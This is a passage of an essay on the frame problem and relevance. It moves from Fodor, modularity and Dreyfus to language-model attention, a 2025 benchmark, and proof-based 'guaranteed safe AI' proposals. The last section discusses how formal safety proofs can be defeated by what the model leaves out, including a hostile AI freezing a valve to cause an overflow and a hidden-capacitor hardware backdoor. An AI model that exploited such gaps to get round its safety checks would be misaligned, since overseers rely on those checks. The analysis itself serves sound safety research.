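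As a fallback, Fodor allowed that a mind could treat everything it believes as one enormous representation, so that even the simplicity of the whole would count as local. But he thought this was far too much to search just to decide whether to take an umbrella on a cloudy day. This objection is about time, and it is a better one. Suppose we want the simplest acceptable set of beliefs, and we could keep or drop each of 20 beliefs. That gives about a million combinations. With 50 beliefs there are about 10¹⁵, and a program that checked a million combinations a second would need some 36 years. Real programs use shortcuts that skip most of the combinations, but they may also skip the best one.

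Wilson doubts that people do anything so demanding. Fodor points out that preferring simpler theories is part of being rational, but Wilson replies that a norm of rationality doesn't show how anyone thinks. The first family compares the cat with the guest, the draught and the child. They don't consider whether the cat would complicate their views on Roman history, and we have no reason to think that a hidden process checks this for them.

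Wilson also denies that computation is local at all. A computer derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B" only if its system includes a rule for doing so, so a symbol's effect depends on the rest of the system. This is true, but it is a weaker objection, because Fodor can reply that the rule stays the same whichever theory the computer is evaluating.

### Many narrow specialists

Defenders of massive modularity, including Carruthers and several evolutionary psychologists, accept that thinking has to be fast and conclude that the whole mind consists of specialised systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers needs a looser notion of a module than Fodor's. A module in Carruthers's sense can draw on some of the information outside its own store, but not all of it. On this view, each module makes only a small search, and the mind's flexibility comes from the number of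 modules and the ways they combine.

*How to Stop Thinking* (Stephens 2008), a defence of Carruthers, uses the example of choosing which shoes to wear. We consider the weather, comfort and where we are going, but not the name of the person who stitched the soles. On a modular account, one system might deal with the weather and another with how we will look to other people, and the question of who stitched the soles would never arise.

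Fodor objected that something has to send each piece of information to the right specialist. It would have to deal with every subject, so it could not be a specialist itself. He called this the input problem. Clark Barrett (2005) replied by comparing specialists to enzymes. Each enzyme in a cell binds only the molecules that fit it, so nothing has to direct molecules to the right enzyme. Similarly, the senses could put their results into a shared space, and each specialist would take up whatever matched its template. This is a good answer because it removes the need for a dispatcher. For thoughts that cross subjects, Carruthers further suggests that language can join the products of different modules in one sentence.

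But the modules still need the right templates. Suppose the manufacturer announces that one worker used faulty glue and tells customers to check the name inside the shoe. The stitcher's name now matters, but if no module has a template that fits it, the name will stay in the shared space and have no effect. People would cope with this easily, so a modular theory has to explain how modules acquire new templates or how existing templates respond to something so unexpected.

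Stephens recognises a related weakness in Carruthers's account, which appeals to context to explain which memories a module retrieves. This threatens to be circular, because we have to judge what is relevant in order to recognise the context. Stephens hopes to fill the gap with the shortcuts we use to understand one another's speech. Those shortcuts work partly because speakers choose their words to help us, as the guest's question about dinner showed, but nobody arranges a wardrobe or a lake bed to help us in this way.

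The evidence that our minds are built this way is also thin. For example, some researchers proposed a module for reasoning about social exchange, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people who have trouble with such reasoning also have other social impairments. Fodor's own complaint was of this kind. Pinker writes in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005) that Fodor granted that a massively modular system could succeed at inference to the best explanation, but rejected it as implausible on other grounds.

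### Competing for a broadcast

Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem*, also start from specialists but give them a way to share their results with the whole mind. The psychologist Bernard Baars had developed global workspace theory as an account of what consciousness does, and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan joined him in applying it to Fodor's problem. In outline, it works like this:

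1. Many specialist processes run at the same time, each on its own material.
2. They compete for access to a shared workspace.
3. The workspace broadcasts the winner's message to all the specialists, which respond to it and compete again.

Suppose a host with dinner in the oven is waiting for Mary and hears on the radio that a water main has burst. The workspace broadcasts the news, and most specialists don't respond. The specialist that stores Mary's route home responds, and in the next round it broadcasts that she drives along the flooded road. A specialist concerned with dinner then responds, and the host turns down the oven. No part of the mind had to go through the host's beliefs and sort the relevant from the irrelevant.

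Checking messages in parallel can save a lot of time. If 1,000 specialists each need a hundredth of a second to check a message, they will take ten seconds one after another but only a hundredth of a second all at once. The broadcasts still form a single train of thought, because only one message is broadcast at a time. Human brains contain many processes that run in parallel, which makes this a more plausible account of how we cope than one long search. Shanahan and Baars argue that if the frame problem is a genuine puzzle, the brain must contain a solution to it.

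The competition still needs explaining. Mary's flooded road ought to beat the host's memory of a flooded tent, but whether it does depends on what makes a specialist's bid strong. If habit or vividness makes a bid strong, the tent may win. If relevance does, each specialist needs some way to estimate how relevant its own message is. Learning could provide a rough estimate, much as it provides the order of cues in take-the-best.

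Broadcasting one message at a time also makes it easy to miss facts that matter only together. Neither the layer of algae nor the laboratory's finding was useful to the astronomer without the other. Neither broadcast alone would prompt a specialist process on the Sun to respond. That process would connect the two only if it or another process stored the first message until the second arrived.

### What to look up

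Shanahan made a simpler point about speed in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, using the example of a search for pages about both bananas and mandolins. A search engine can reach any page on the web without going through them all, because it has built an index beforehand that lists the pages on which each word occurs. Suppose the index covers ten billion pages, of which five million mention bananas and 100,000 mention mandolins. The search engine only has to check the 100,000 against the list for bananas.

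Fodor's worry about the umbrella is weaker if the mind has an index. It would be stronger if the mind had to work like a Turing machine, the simple device Alan Turing used to define computation in 1936. A Turing machine moves along its tape one square at a time, so it may have to pass over everything it has stored to find one item. But Samuels notes that classical models of the mind almost always assume a memory with addresses, from which a program can fetch an item directly. Pinker likewise protests that when he called the mind a computational system, he did not mean that it has the architecture of a Turing machine.

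However, an index is useful only if the astronomer knows what to search for. If she searches for "dim Sun", she won't find a survey of a lake bed that contains neither word. She would find it at once by searching for "algae", but to try that she would already have to suspect that pond life could tell her something about the Sun. An engine that also returned pages on connected topics might help her, as long as somebody had already recorded the connection between algae and sunlight in the index.

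### Is this a problem for classical computation?

Samuels argues in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* (2010) that critics have treated several problems as one. He thinks that some of these problems arise only if we greatly overestimate what people can do, for instance by supposing that they always take account of everything relevant. Others depend on a mistaken view of what the classical theory is committed to, and the rest are hard research questions for any theory of thinking. According to Sprevak's summary in *Computation and cognitive science* (2010), Samuels concludes that rival theories deal with holism and global properties no better than the classical one, and perhaps worse.

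Fodor also argued from the failures of cognitive science. In 1983 he announced a "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", by which the more global a process is, the less anybody understands it. Psychologists had made good progress on vision and very little on reasoning, and he took this to show the limits of computation. Samuels attributes the same pattern to the difficulty of testing. An experimenter can control what reaches a person's eyes and measure what she sees, but can't control everything she believes when she changes her mind. If he is right, we should expect slow progress whether or not the mind is a classical computer. He does not claim that classical researchers have solved the problem, and in 2018 he still listed relevance as a matter of "genuine concern" to them.

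In *LOT 2* (2008), where he returned to his theory that we think in an inner language, Fodor still held that computation over local form could not account for this kind of inference. He also repeated that a mind relying on heuristics would still have to choose the right one. This objection concerns relevance more than simplicity, and Ludwig and Schneider do not rebut it. They treat relevance as a separate, empirical problem, which nobody has shown to be insoluble but many people think is unsolved.

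### Speed and certification

Most of these proposals are about how a mind can think in reasonable time. Carruthers's modules keep each search small, a global workspace lets many searches run at once, and an index does the work in advance. Ludwig and Schneider make the more basic point that Fodor's argument doesn't rule out a classical explanation of how we judge a whole theory. None of these proposals offers, or was meant to offer, a way to certify a relevance bound.

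If a mind were massively modular, a designer who knew every module and everything it could consult might be able to list all the facts the mind can use when it chooses shoes. She could tell from the list which facts the mind will ignore, but not whether those facts matter. To find that out, she would have to study shoes, glue and manufacturers.

Simplicity makes her task harder, as the first family's breakfast shows. Their theory that the cat did it needs one assumption, and its rival needs three. Suppose the family has left three facts off its list: the doors were locked, there were no tracks in the snow outside, and next door's dog, which barks at every cat, was silent all night. Each fact adds one assumption to the cat theory. With any one of them added, the cat theory is still simpler, with two assumptions against three, but with all three added it needs four and the rival becomes simpler.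 Someone who tested the omitted facts one at a time would find that none changed the verdict, and would therefore approve a list that leads to the wrong verdict.

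## Doing without lists of facts: skill, affordances and learned networks (to 2026)

The family's theory about the cat, the beliefs of Fodor's telephoning robot and the logicians' premises were all sets of sentences. But someone who crosses a room without bumping into the furniture doesn't seem to consult any sentences about chairs. Some philosophers therefore suspect that the relevance problem arises only for a mind that stores its knowledge as a list of facts it has to search.

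### A regress of contexts

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been raising this suspicion with AI researchers since the 1960s, when he taught at MIT. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that Marvin Minsky hoped to give computers common sense by storing a few million facts. Dreyfus thought the hard part was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation. Minsky's frames don't help, because a program has to recognise a birthday party before it can call up the frame for one, and to recognise the party it must already treat the candles as relevant and the wallpaper as irrelevant.

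Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes a fuller version that Dreyfus published in 1992. To interpret two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must separate features such as hair from shadows and highlights, which it can do only if it knows it is looking at, say, a domestic scene where faces are likely. It must in turn recognise that scene by its relevant features, such as people rather than clouds, and this leads to "a regress of contexts".

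The argument assumes that the program has to settle either the context or the features first. It could settle both together. Suppose a program scores how well each reading of the dots fits each reading of the outline around them, with these invented numbers:

| | Outline is a face | Outline is a cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Dots are eyes | 8 | 1 |
| Dots are birds | 1 | 4 |

The program selects eyes and a face together because that pair has the highest score, so it doesn't have to settle either one first. The regress is a real difficulty for the programs Dreyfus was arguing against, which apply one explicit rule after another, but it is a much weaker objection to programs in general. This program still compares only the readings in its table, so it will get the dots wrong if they are holes in the paper.

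### Skilled response

Dreyfus took his alternative from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He argues that when we are good at something, the situation draws a response from us without our first representing it and working out what to do. Each success or failure then changes how the next situation looks to us. A teacher who knows her classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners but attends to the chalk marks on the board. If the room gets too warm, she opens a window. She takes for granted that writing on the board won't affect the windows, even if she writes "open windows".

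Dreyfus did not think that robotics had achieved this. In 1986 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks published a paper on robots that keep consulting their sensors instead of an internal description of the world. Such a robot would have no record of the spoon in the cupboard that could become outdated. Dreyfus calls this an important advance. But Brooks's robots, like ants, respond only to a small set of fixed features, so the designer has settled beforehand what can be relevant. In Dreyfus's words, they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". He says the same of Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game about penguins kicking blocks of ice. When a block came close, a rule determined the response, and the program never learned that anything new mattered.

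Dreyfus found a better model in Walter Freeman's work on how rabbits recognize smells. When a rabbit sniffs, the activity across its whole olfactory bulb settles into one of several stable patterns. Each pattern corresponds to a class of smells and reflects what those smells have meant to the rabbit, for example that food is near. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all the other patterns shift a little. Everything the rabbit has learned about smells can therefore affect its next response without a search through stored items.

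This is a promising answer to the question of speed, but it doesn't separate brains from computers, since Dreyfus reports that Freeman programmed his model on a digital computer. Dreyfus thought the obstacle to humanlike AI was that things matter to us because of our needs, bodies and culture, so the program would also need a detailed model of a human body and its motivations. He saw no chance of anyone building that.

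Dreyfus also addressed Fodor's version of the problem, in which anything may be relevant. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and an experienced bettor who hears of this can see that it matters. Dreyfus had once found this ability almost magical, but by 2007 he thought it was no longer a mystery, because experience changes our brains so that we feel relevance directly.

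The classroom example supports this better than the racecourse example does. The teacher has spent years among windows and blackboards, but a bettor may never have come across an allergic horse. To see that goldenrod matters, she has to connect racing with what she knows about hay fever, which her experience of races hasn't prepared her to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that Dreyfus appeals to our background familiarity with the world without explaining how it lets us work out what is relevant.

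Wheeler treats these as separate problems. Within one context, he thinks, special-purpose links between perception and action can solve the problem, like the one a fielder uses when she runs so as to keep the angle of her gaze constant. Moving between contexts is harder, because nobody can say how many there are. For this he proposes what he calls continuous reciprocal causation, in which a system's many parts continuously influence one another, so that no central part has to choose what matters. Wheeler allows such a system to contain some representations that are tied to particular actions, while Dreyfus thinks that any representation brings the frame problem back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Erik Rietveld among those who share their broadly Heideggerian approach.

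The parts of a thunderstorm also influence one another continuously, but a thunderstorm isn't sensitive to relevance. Wheeler describes a kind of system that could respond well, but doesn't explain what makes its responses the right ones. The obvious answer is learning, which Dreyfus also relies on. In the classroom, he says, we respond to a change only if changes like it have turned out to be significant in the past. That is usually sensible, but a faulty heater can fill the room with odorless carbon monoxide without even the most experienced teacher responding.

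### Uses that nobody can list

A more recent argument starts from biology and reaches a stronger conclusion. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use the psychologist James Gibson's term *affordance* for what an environment offers an agent, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents us from entering. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

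1. General intelligence requires finding new affordances, as when someone stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.
2. Nobody can list in advance all the uses of an object, and we can't deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from the objects, properties and relations that its programmer has defined, so it can only recombine them.
4. So an algorithm cannot find a use that was not already at least implicit in those definitions.
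5. Organisms can find such uses.
6. So organisms are not algorithms, and algorithms alone cannot achieve general intelligence.

Their main example is an engine block. It can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down paper or crack coconuts on a corner. We cannot infer that it will crack a coconut from knowing that it makes a good paperweight.

Roli and colleagues also imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only the engine block. Moving at random, the robot may bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. It may also learn that it can push the block to the left. They ask how the robot could know that the first discovery will help and the second won't. If the solution takes several steps and only the last brings a measurable improvement, the robot can find it only by luck.

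This is a fair description of a hard search problem, and random movement would be a poor way to solve it. But the argument also needs step 4 to follow from steps 2 and 3, and "cannot be listed" does not imply "cannot be computed" or "cannot be learned". Nobody can write out all the prime numbers, yet a short program can test whether any given number is prime. Similarly, a filter trained on this year's junk emails can catch most of next year's, even though nobody can list them in advance.

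The same is true of the engine block. We can't deduce that it can crack a coconut from its use as a paperweight, but both uses follow from its weight, shape and hardness. A program that can simulate collisions between solid objects could try the coconut against every surface in the room and find the corner of the block that breaks it, even if no one had entered "nutcracker" as a use. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find this use if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They would count the discovery as implicit in the program's definitions. But if "implicit" covers everything that follows from the mechanics of solid bodies, a program limited to what is implicit can still discover a great deal that nobody foresaw.

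Their claim that all algorithms work deductively has a similar weakness. A program that estimates the average height in a town from a sample of 100 residents follows fixed rules at every step, but its inference is inductive because the conclusion goes beyond the evidence and may be false.

Roli and colleagues anticipate an objection from deep learning, the training of large networks on data, and answer that such a network can detect correlations only among variables that someone has defined, and that its designers choose the measure of success. This is true, but evolution also gave us our senses and our hunger. Roli and colleagues would reply that an organism's goals are its own because it continually builds and repairs itself, whereas a machine's output depends entirely on its input and not on any history of its own organisation. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Thoughts on paper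 How Organisms Come to Know the World*, objects that a language model's trained weights are just such a history. This answers the claim about inputs, since two networks with different training can respond differently to the same question. It doesn't answer the claim about self-repair, because a network's weights don't repair themselves.

### Relevance and wanting

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, put self-maintenance at the centre of their account. They argue that an algorithm exists by definition in what Savage called a small world, where every problem is already well defined, while an organism lives in a large world and first has to turn an ill-defined situation into a problem it can solve. They call this relevance realization, a term from their co-author, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. An organism does it, they propose, by setting competing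 strategies against one another and switching between them as its situation changes, a process they compare with natural selection.

They argue that no algorithm can fully capture this process, because the organism's goals, possible actions and affordances keep reshaping one another. They also hold that nothing can be relevant to a system that doesn't want anything. Bacteria have to keep themselves alive, so some things are good or bad for them. They say an algorithm has no such stake and so never encounters the problem of relevance.

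An organism's desires help explain why it takes up one question and not another. Once there is a question, though, what bears on the answer need not depend on what the reasoner wants. The algae in the lake bed are evidence about the Sun whether or not the astronomer cares, and a spoon left in the cupboard matters to making tea even if the robot has no desire for tea. A designer can give the robot a goal but can't easily give it a complete account of what is relevant to that goal.

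Even if relevance realization is not a computation, a machine might imitate an organism's sense of relevance very closely. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish simulating a process on a computer from showing that the process is itself a computation. We can simulate a storm without thinking that storms compute. Roli and colleagues concede that their argument might have no practical importance if nobody could tell such an imitation from the real thing, although they think their account would still explain organisms better. Jaeger (2023) is a little more cautious than the joint paper of 2022 and calls true general intelligence "extremely unlikely" within the current algorithmic framework. In July 2026 he was still presenting relevance realization as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI, in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

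In the earlier paper, Roli and colleagues concede that we can always extend a formal model to include a new behaviour that doesn't fit, but they hold that the extending never ends. This concession matters more for relevance bounds than the paper's conclusion about computers. If nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, a designer can't certify a safety rule by checking each one.

She may still be able to say something about all of them at once. If the block weighs 150 kilograms and falls to the floor from a shelf two metres high, it releases about 2,900 joules, whatever anyone intended by pushing it off. This covers uses that no one has thought of, because it relies on a law of physics instead of a list. But it covers only the effects of the fall, and she could not learn from it that oil left in the cylinders might catch fire.

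### How attention selects

In this dispute, large language models serve as a working example of a system that stores no list of beliefs. Each model is a network that produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Engineers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions of the next token in a huge collection of writing. Its context is the text available to the model when it answers, including the user's question.

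Most current models select from the context by a method called attention. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the token it is working on with the key of every token available to it, and the closer the match, the higher the score. If sᵢ is the score of item i, the network converts the scores into proportions as follows:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

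It then adds up the values of all the items, each multiplied by its proportion aᵢ. Suppose the question is whether Mary will be late for dinner. With invented scores, and with whole sentences standing in for tokens, the calculation might give this:

| Item in the context | Score | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Mary drives home along Mill Lane | 3 | 0.70 |
| A water main has burst in Mill Lane | 2 | 0.26 |
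| The host is roasting lamb | 0 | 0.03 |
| The radio is on the kitchen shelf | −1 | 0.01 |

Standard attention weights items using an exponential function, which is never zero, so in principle every item in the context has some influence. No one has specified in advance that kitchen furniture, for example, is irrelevant to traffic. Within the context, this comes close to what Fodor meant by isotropy, since any item may turn out to affect any conclusion.

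The network repeats the calculation many times, in parallel and in successive layers, which helps with facts that matter only in combination. An early layer can combine information from the sentences about the water main and Mary's route, and in a later layer the combined information may score far higher than either sentence did alone. A global workspace would have to hold the first fact until the second arrived, but attention can process both together. If the astronomer's context contained the thick layer of algae and the laboratory's finding, a suitably trained network could connect them without testing beliefs pair by pair.

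Dreyfus's regress doesn't arise here either, because the network doesn't have to identify the context before it looks for relevant features. Both emerge together, layer by layer. Dreyfus thought that a machine would need a model of our bodies and desires before our concerns could guide it. The network has no body, but it seems that it can get a good deal of that guidance from text, because the people who wrote the text have bodies and mostly write about what matters to them.

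If each token attends to all those before it, a context of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 scores for each run of the calculation, and one of 100,000 tokens needs about five billion. Computers handle this by calculating many scores at once. Some models reduce the computation by scoring only nearby or preselected tokens, which again excludes some items beforehand.

A high proportion also doesn't prove relevance. The scores reflect what helped the network during training, so the network can give a decisive fact very little influence if nothing like it mattered then.

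The context itself is a more serious limit. A fact outside it can affect the answer only through the weights, which record what the network learned in training and so don't include a water main that burst this morning. A model with a search tool can bring such news into its context if it searches for the right thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think the frame problem arises for networks as well as for classical programs. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, similarly expect that any machine that learns meaning from language will face a contemporary version of it.

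### A test on thirteen models

Oka (2025) turned the frame problem into a prompt in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. The model plays a guide in a city where ten things are going on, including an old café, a broken-down car, children playing in a square, windows flashing in a distant building, an apartment block that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library and then take a train to a museum, but construction has closed the path near the café. The model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, and then suggest a route.

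Oka gave this prompt to 12 models, one of them in two versions, without any worked examples, and ran it five times on each. GPT-4o marked the answers on six criteria, including the selection of relevant information and adaptability, with ten points for each. These are some of the average scores out of 60:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
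| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 |
| Phi 1 | 0.0 |

Oka concludes that some of the commercial models are beginning to give substantial answers to problems that many people had thought intractable. The scores are weak evidence for this. A single model marked all the answers, including its own, and no human checked the marking, a limitation that Oka acknowledges. The low scores may also reflect difficulty in following the prompt more than poor judgement of relevance. The two versions of Llama 3.2 3B are the same size, but the one that scored 27.8 had extra training in following instructions, and the other sometimes gave no answer at all.

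A deeper flaw in the prompt as a test of the frame problem is that it supplies the ten candidate facts. Dennett's R2D1 had to generate its own implications before it could sort them, whereas here someone has already selected the facts, as with the cues for German cities. Even so, sorting them was not always easy. According to GPT-4o's own comments, ChatGPT 4o sometimes ignored the flashing windows and sometimes took them into account. This inconsistency may be a fault, or a reasonable response to a fact whose relevance is unclear, since flashing windows could mean a party or a fire.

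A harder test would leave out a fact that the route depends on and check whether the model asks for it. Another would mention the collapsing building among hundreds of irrelevant details and check whether they distract the model. A model could do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other.

### Fodor's missing formalism

In 1983 Fodor wrote, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, that there were "no computational formalisms" for bringing a whole belief system to bear on a single question, and that nobody knew how to develop them. That is no longer true, even setting Oka's scores aside. A current language model, asked what might delay Mary, can mention burst water mains, football crowds and a strike at her son's school, although no programmer linked any of these to dinner. The network draws on a large amount of information from every subject within seconds. This refutes the view that Fodor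 showed no computer could do this.

Fodor's pessimism about explanation has held up better. Engineers can describe exactly how they train a network and how attention works, but they usually can't say why a particular network uses one fact and not another. Fodor complained that frames gave AI researchers a notation without a theory of relevance, and a similar complaint applies to a network's billions of weights. We also don't know whether people find what is relevant in the same way as a language model, which may be what Dennett called a cognitive wheel, a design that works but is unlike anything in biology.

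The success of these models also doesn't establish a bound on what is relevant. A designer can list everything an answer depends on, namely the context, the weights and any random numbers used to choose the words. But she can't tell from this list whether the facts left out matter, just as she couldn't from the list of what a modular mind can consult. Opening hours are not among the ten facts in Oka's prompt, and a model could score 60 out of 60 while sending the visitor to a library that is closed for the day.

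## Safety proofs for AI from 2023: where they assume a relevance bound

An AI system that runs a laboratory or a power station could do serious damage by failing to consider something relevant. To prevent this, some researchers have proposed since 2023 that such a system should be allowed to act only after somebody has proved mathematically that its actions are safe.

*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes a way to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The main tool is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a mathematical proof that running it will satisfy a written specification. Computer chips would not run a program without a valid proof, and a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without one.

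Under this scheme we wouldn't have to trust the AI that writes the program and the proof, because a checker would reject any proof that contained a mistake. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker only 300 lines long.

This is a good answer to the problem of trust, but a proof also needs a mathematical description of its subject. A program's text largely provides that description, but the description of a DNA machine may have to include chemistry and the human body. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems", though they also list bounding the error when we describe a physical device as a computation as an unsolved problem.

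Another problem on their list is to prove that a device will detect every physically possible attempt to tamper with it. They suggest sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, electromagnetic radiation, acceleration, pressure, "etc." The sensor list is open-ended, like McCarthy's conditions for using a rowboat, but a theorem would need a complete one. A thief who slowly dissolves the casing with a solvent might not trigger any of the sensors named.

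### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a wider family of such proposals. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, relies on three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
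- **Verifier:** a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails.

For DNA synthesis, the specification might be that the machine rejects any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. Without a world model, we could prove that the machine never produces certain sequences, but not that the sequences it does produce are harmless.

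Dalrymple and colleagues set three conditions in their Definition 3.1. The specification should encode the risks that society is willing to accept. The verifier should guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are "relevant to the safety specification" and, if feasible, should allow too much rather than too little. They add that the world model need not be complete, because the right amount of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system.

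Modelling only the relevant effects is sensible, since running a water tank doesn't require a model of Roman history. But someone has to decide which effects are relevant, and the condition holds only if they leave out nothing that matters.

### The step that the proof does not supply

To get from a proof to a safe system, we have to reason like this:

1. In the model, the system always satisfies the specification.
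2. The model covers the world in every respect that bears on the specification.
3. So the system always satisfies the specification in the world.

The verifier establishes only the first statement. The second is the adequacy claim, which the third condition of Definition 3.1 in effect requires to be true. Logicians of action need a similar premise, which *Reasoning about Action* (2011) calls the Causal Completeness Assumption and attributes to Pednault (1989).

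Dalrymple and colleagues also give a more formal definition, in which a guaranteed safe system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, where π is the policy by which the system chooses its actions, m is the world model, ψ is the specification and V is the verifier. The system qualifies if V(π, m) falls in an acceptable range. All four are mathematical objects rather than parts of the actual world, so this definition has no counterpart to the condition about relevant effects. Adding one would be hard, because a verifier can compare a model with another mathematical object but not with a river or a factory.

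*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough, and recommends attaching a separate proof to each case. This is a limit on what we can prove within a model, whereas the model itself can be inadequate even when the proof is short.

### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose a controller has to keep a water tank from overflowing. The level L is a whole number, and the tank overflows if L exceeds 9. At each step the controller sets the valve u to −1 to drain the tank, 0 to do nothing or 1 to fill it. Other inflows and leaks add a disturbance d, which is also −1, 0 or 1 and which the controller can't predict. The model is a single equation, except that an empty tank stays at 0 instead of going below it:

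new L = L + u + d

The controller may do anything at lower levels, but from level 8 up it always drains. If the tank starts at 9 or below, we can prove that it never overflows by considering three cases:

- If L is 7 or less, the valve and the disturbance can add at most 2, so the new level is at most 9.
- If L is 8, the controller drains, so the new level is at most 8 − 1 + 1 = 8.
- If L is 9, the controller drains, so the new level is at most 9 − 1 + 1 = 9.

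A level of 9 or below is therefore always followed by another level of 9 or below. The proof covers every possible sequence of disturbances. The first 20 steps alone allow about 3.5 billion sequences, too many for anyone to test on a real tank.

One winter night the level is 9 and the controller signals the valve to drain. Frost has jammed the valve shut, so nothing drains, but water still flows in from elsewhere. The new level is 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, and the tank overflows.

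The proof is still correct. The model uses one symbol, u, for both the signal and the movement of the valve, and the frost made the two differ. The designer couldn't have discovered this by calculating with the model, because the model has no variable for temperature or the condition of the valve.

Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems through physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which somebody hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logic would not rule out this attack if its model had no variable for the stored charge.

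The tank example also shows a gap in an argument that Tegmark and Omohundro give for relying on proof alone. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of them, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies them. They infer that if a safety property can't be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. The proof about the tank rules out an overflow in every structure that satisfies the equation, but a tank with a frozen valve doesn't satisfy it. A hostile AI that could freeze the valve could therefore cause an overflow despite the proof.

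### Harms that the specification does not mention

Now suppose the valve works all winter and the level never exceeds 9. The water it drains runs into a lane and freezes, and a cyclist falls on the ice. The two cases differ as follows:

| | Frost jams the valve | Drained water freezes in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the model cover everything that bears on the level? | No | Yes |
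| Does the level stay at or below 9? | No | Yes |

The model describes the water level but omits the frost, which affects it. The ice in the lane harms something that neither the model nor the specification mentions. In the cyclist's case, the adequacy claim is true and the system does satisfy its specification. The designer has met the condition about relevant effects, because the lane is irrelevant to whether L exceeds 9. Her mistake was to choose a specification that left out a risk people care about.

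AI researchers call such harms negative side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that designers often formalise "perform task X" when they should formalise performing X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment. A footnote suggests a connection with the frame problem. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar consider incomplete models inevitable in complex settings, whether people write them or machines learn them.

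One remedy in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is to penalise the system for changing its environment. The designer then has to choose which changes to count. If she counts only changes in the tank and the pipes, the system isn't penalised for the ice in the lane. If she counts everything, she has to include trivial changes like Fodor's example of switching on his fridge, which turns every particle in the universe into a "fridgeon", defined as a particle that exists while the fridge is on.

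She could instead write a broader specification, that nobody comes to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm: an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 1 and the cyclist's default is 0.8. If draining the tank gives the cyclist 0.2 and holding the water back would have given her 0.8, draining harmed her. But we can apply this definition to the cyclist only if the model includes her.

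The broader specification also makes the adequacy claim much harder to defend. The model now has to cover whatever can hurt anybody, including roads, weather and bicycles, rather than only what affects the level. A designer can make the claim easier to defend by narrowing the specification, but then her guarantee covers fewer harms.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They write that whether advice is harmful may depend on "diverse facts about the real world in complicated ways", which is very close to what Fodor meant by isotropy.

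### Checking one model against another

A designer can check a simple model by proving that it is what Dalrymple and colleagues call a sound abstraction of a more detailed one. They write the condition as

f∘a ⪯ a∘g

where we read each side from left to right. X is the set of detailed states, and f describes how they change. A is the set of simple states, and g describes how those change. The relation a links each detailed state to the simple states that describe it. Leaving out probabilities, the condition is that for every detailed state x,

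a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x))

On the left, we let the detailed system take a step and then simplify the result. On the right, we simplify first and then let the simple model take a step. Every result on the left must also appear on the right. The simple model may therefore include things that never happen in the detailed system, but it must include everything that does.

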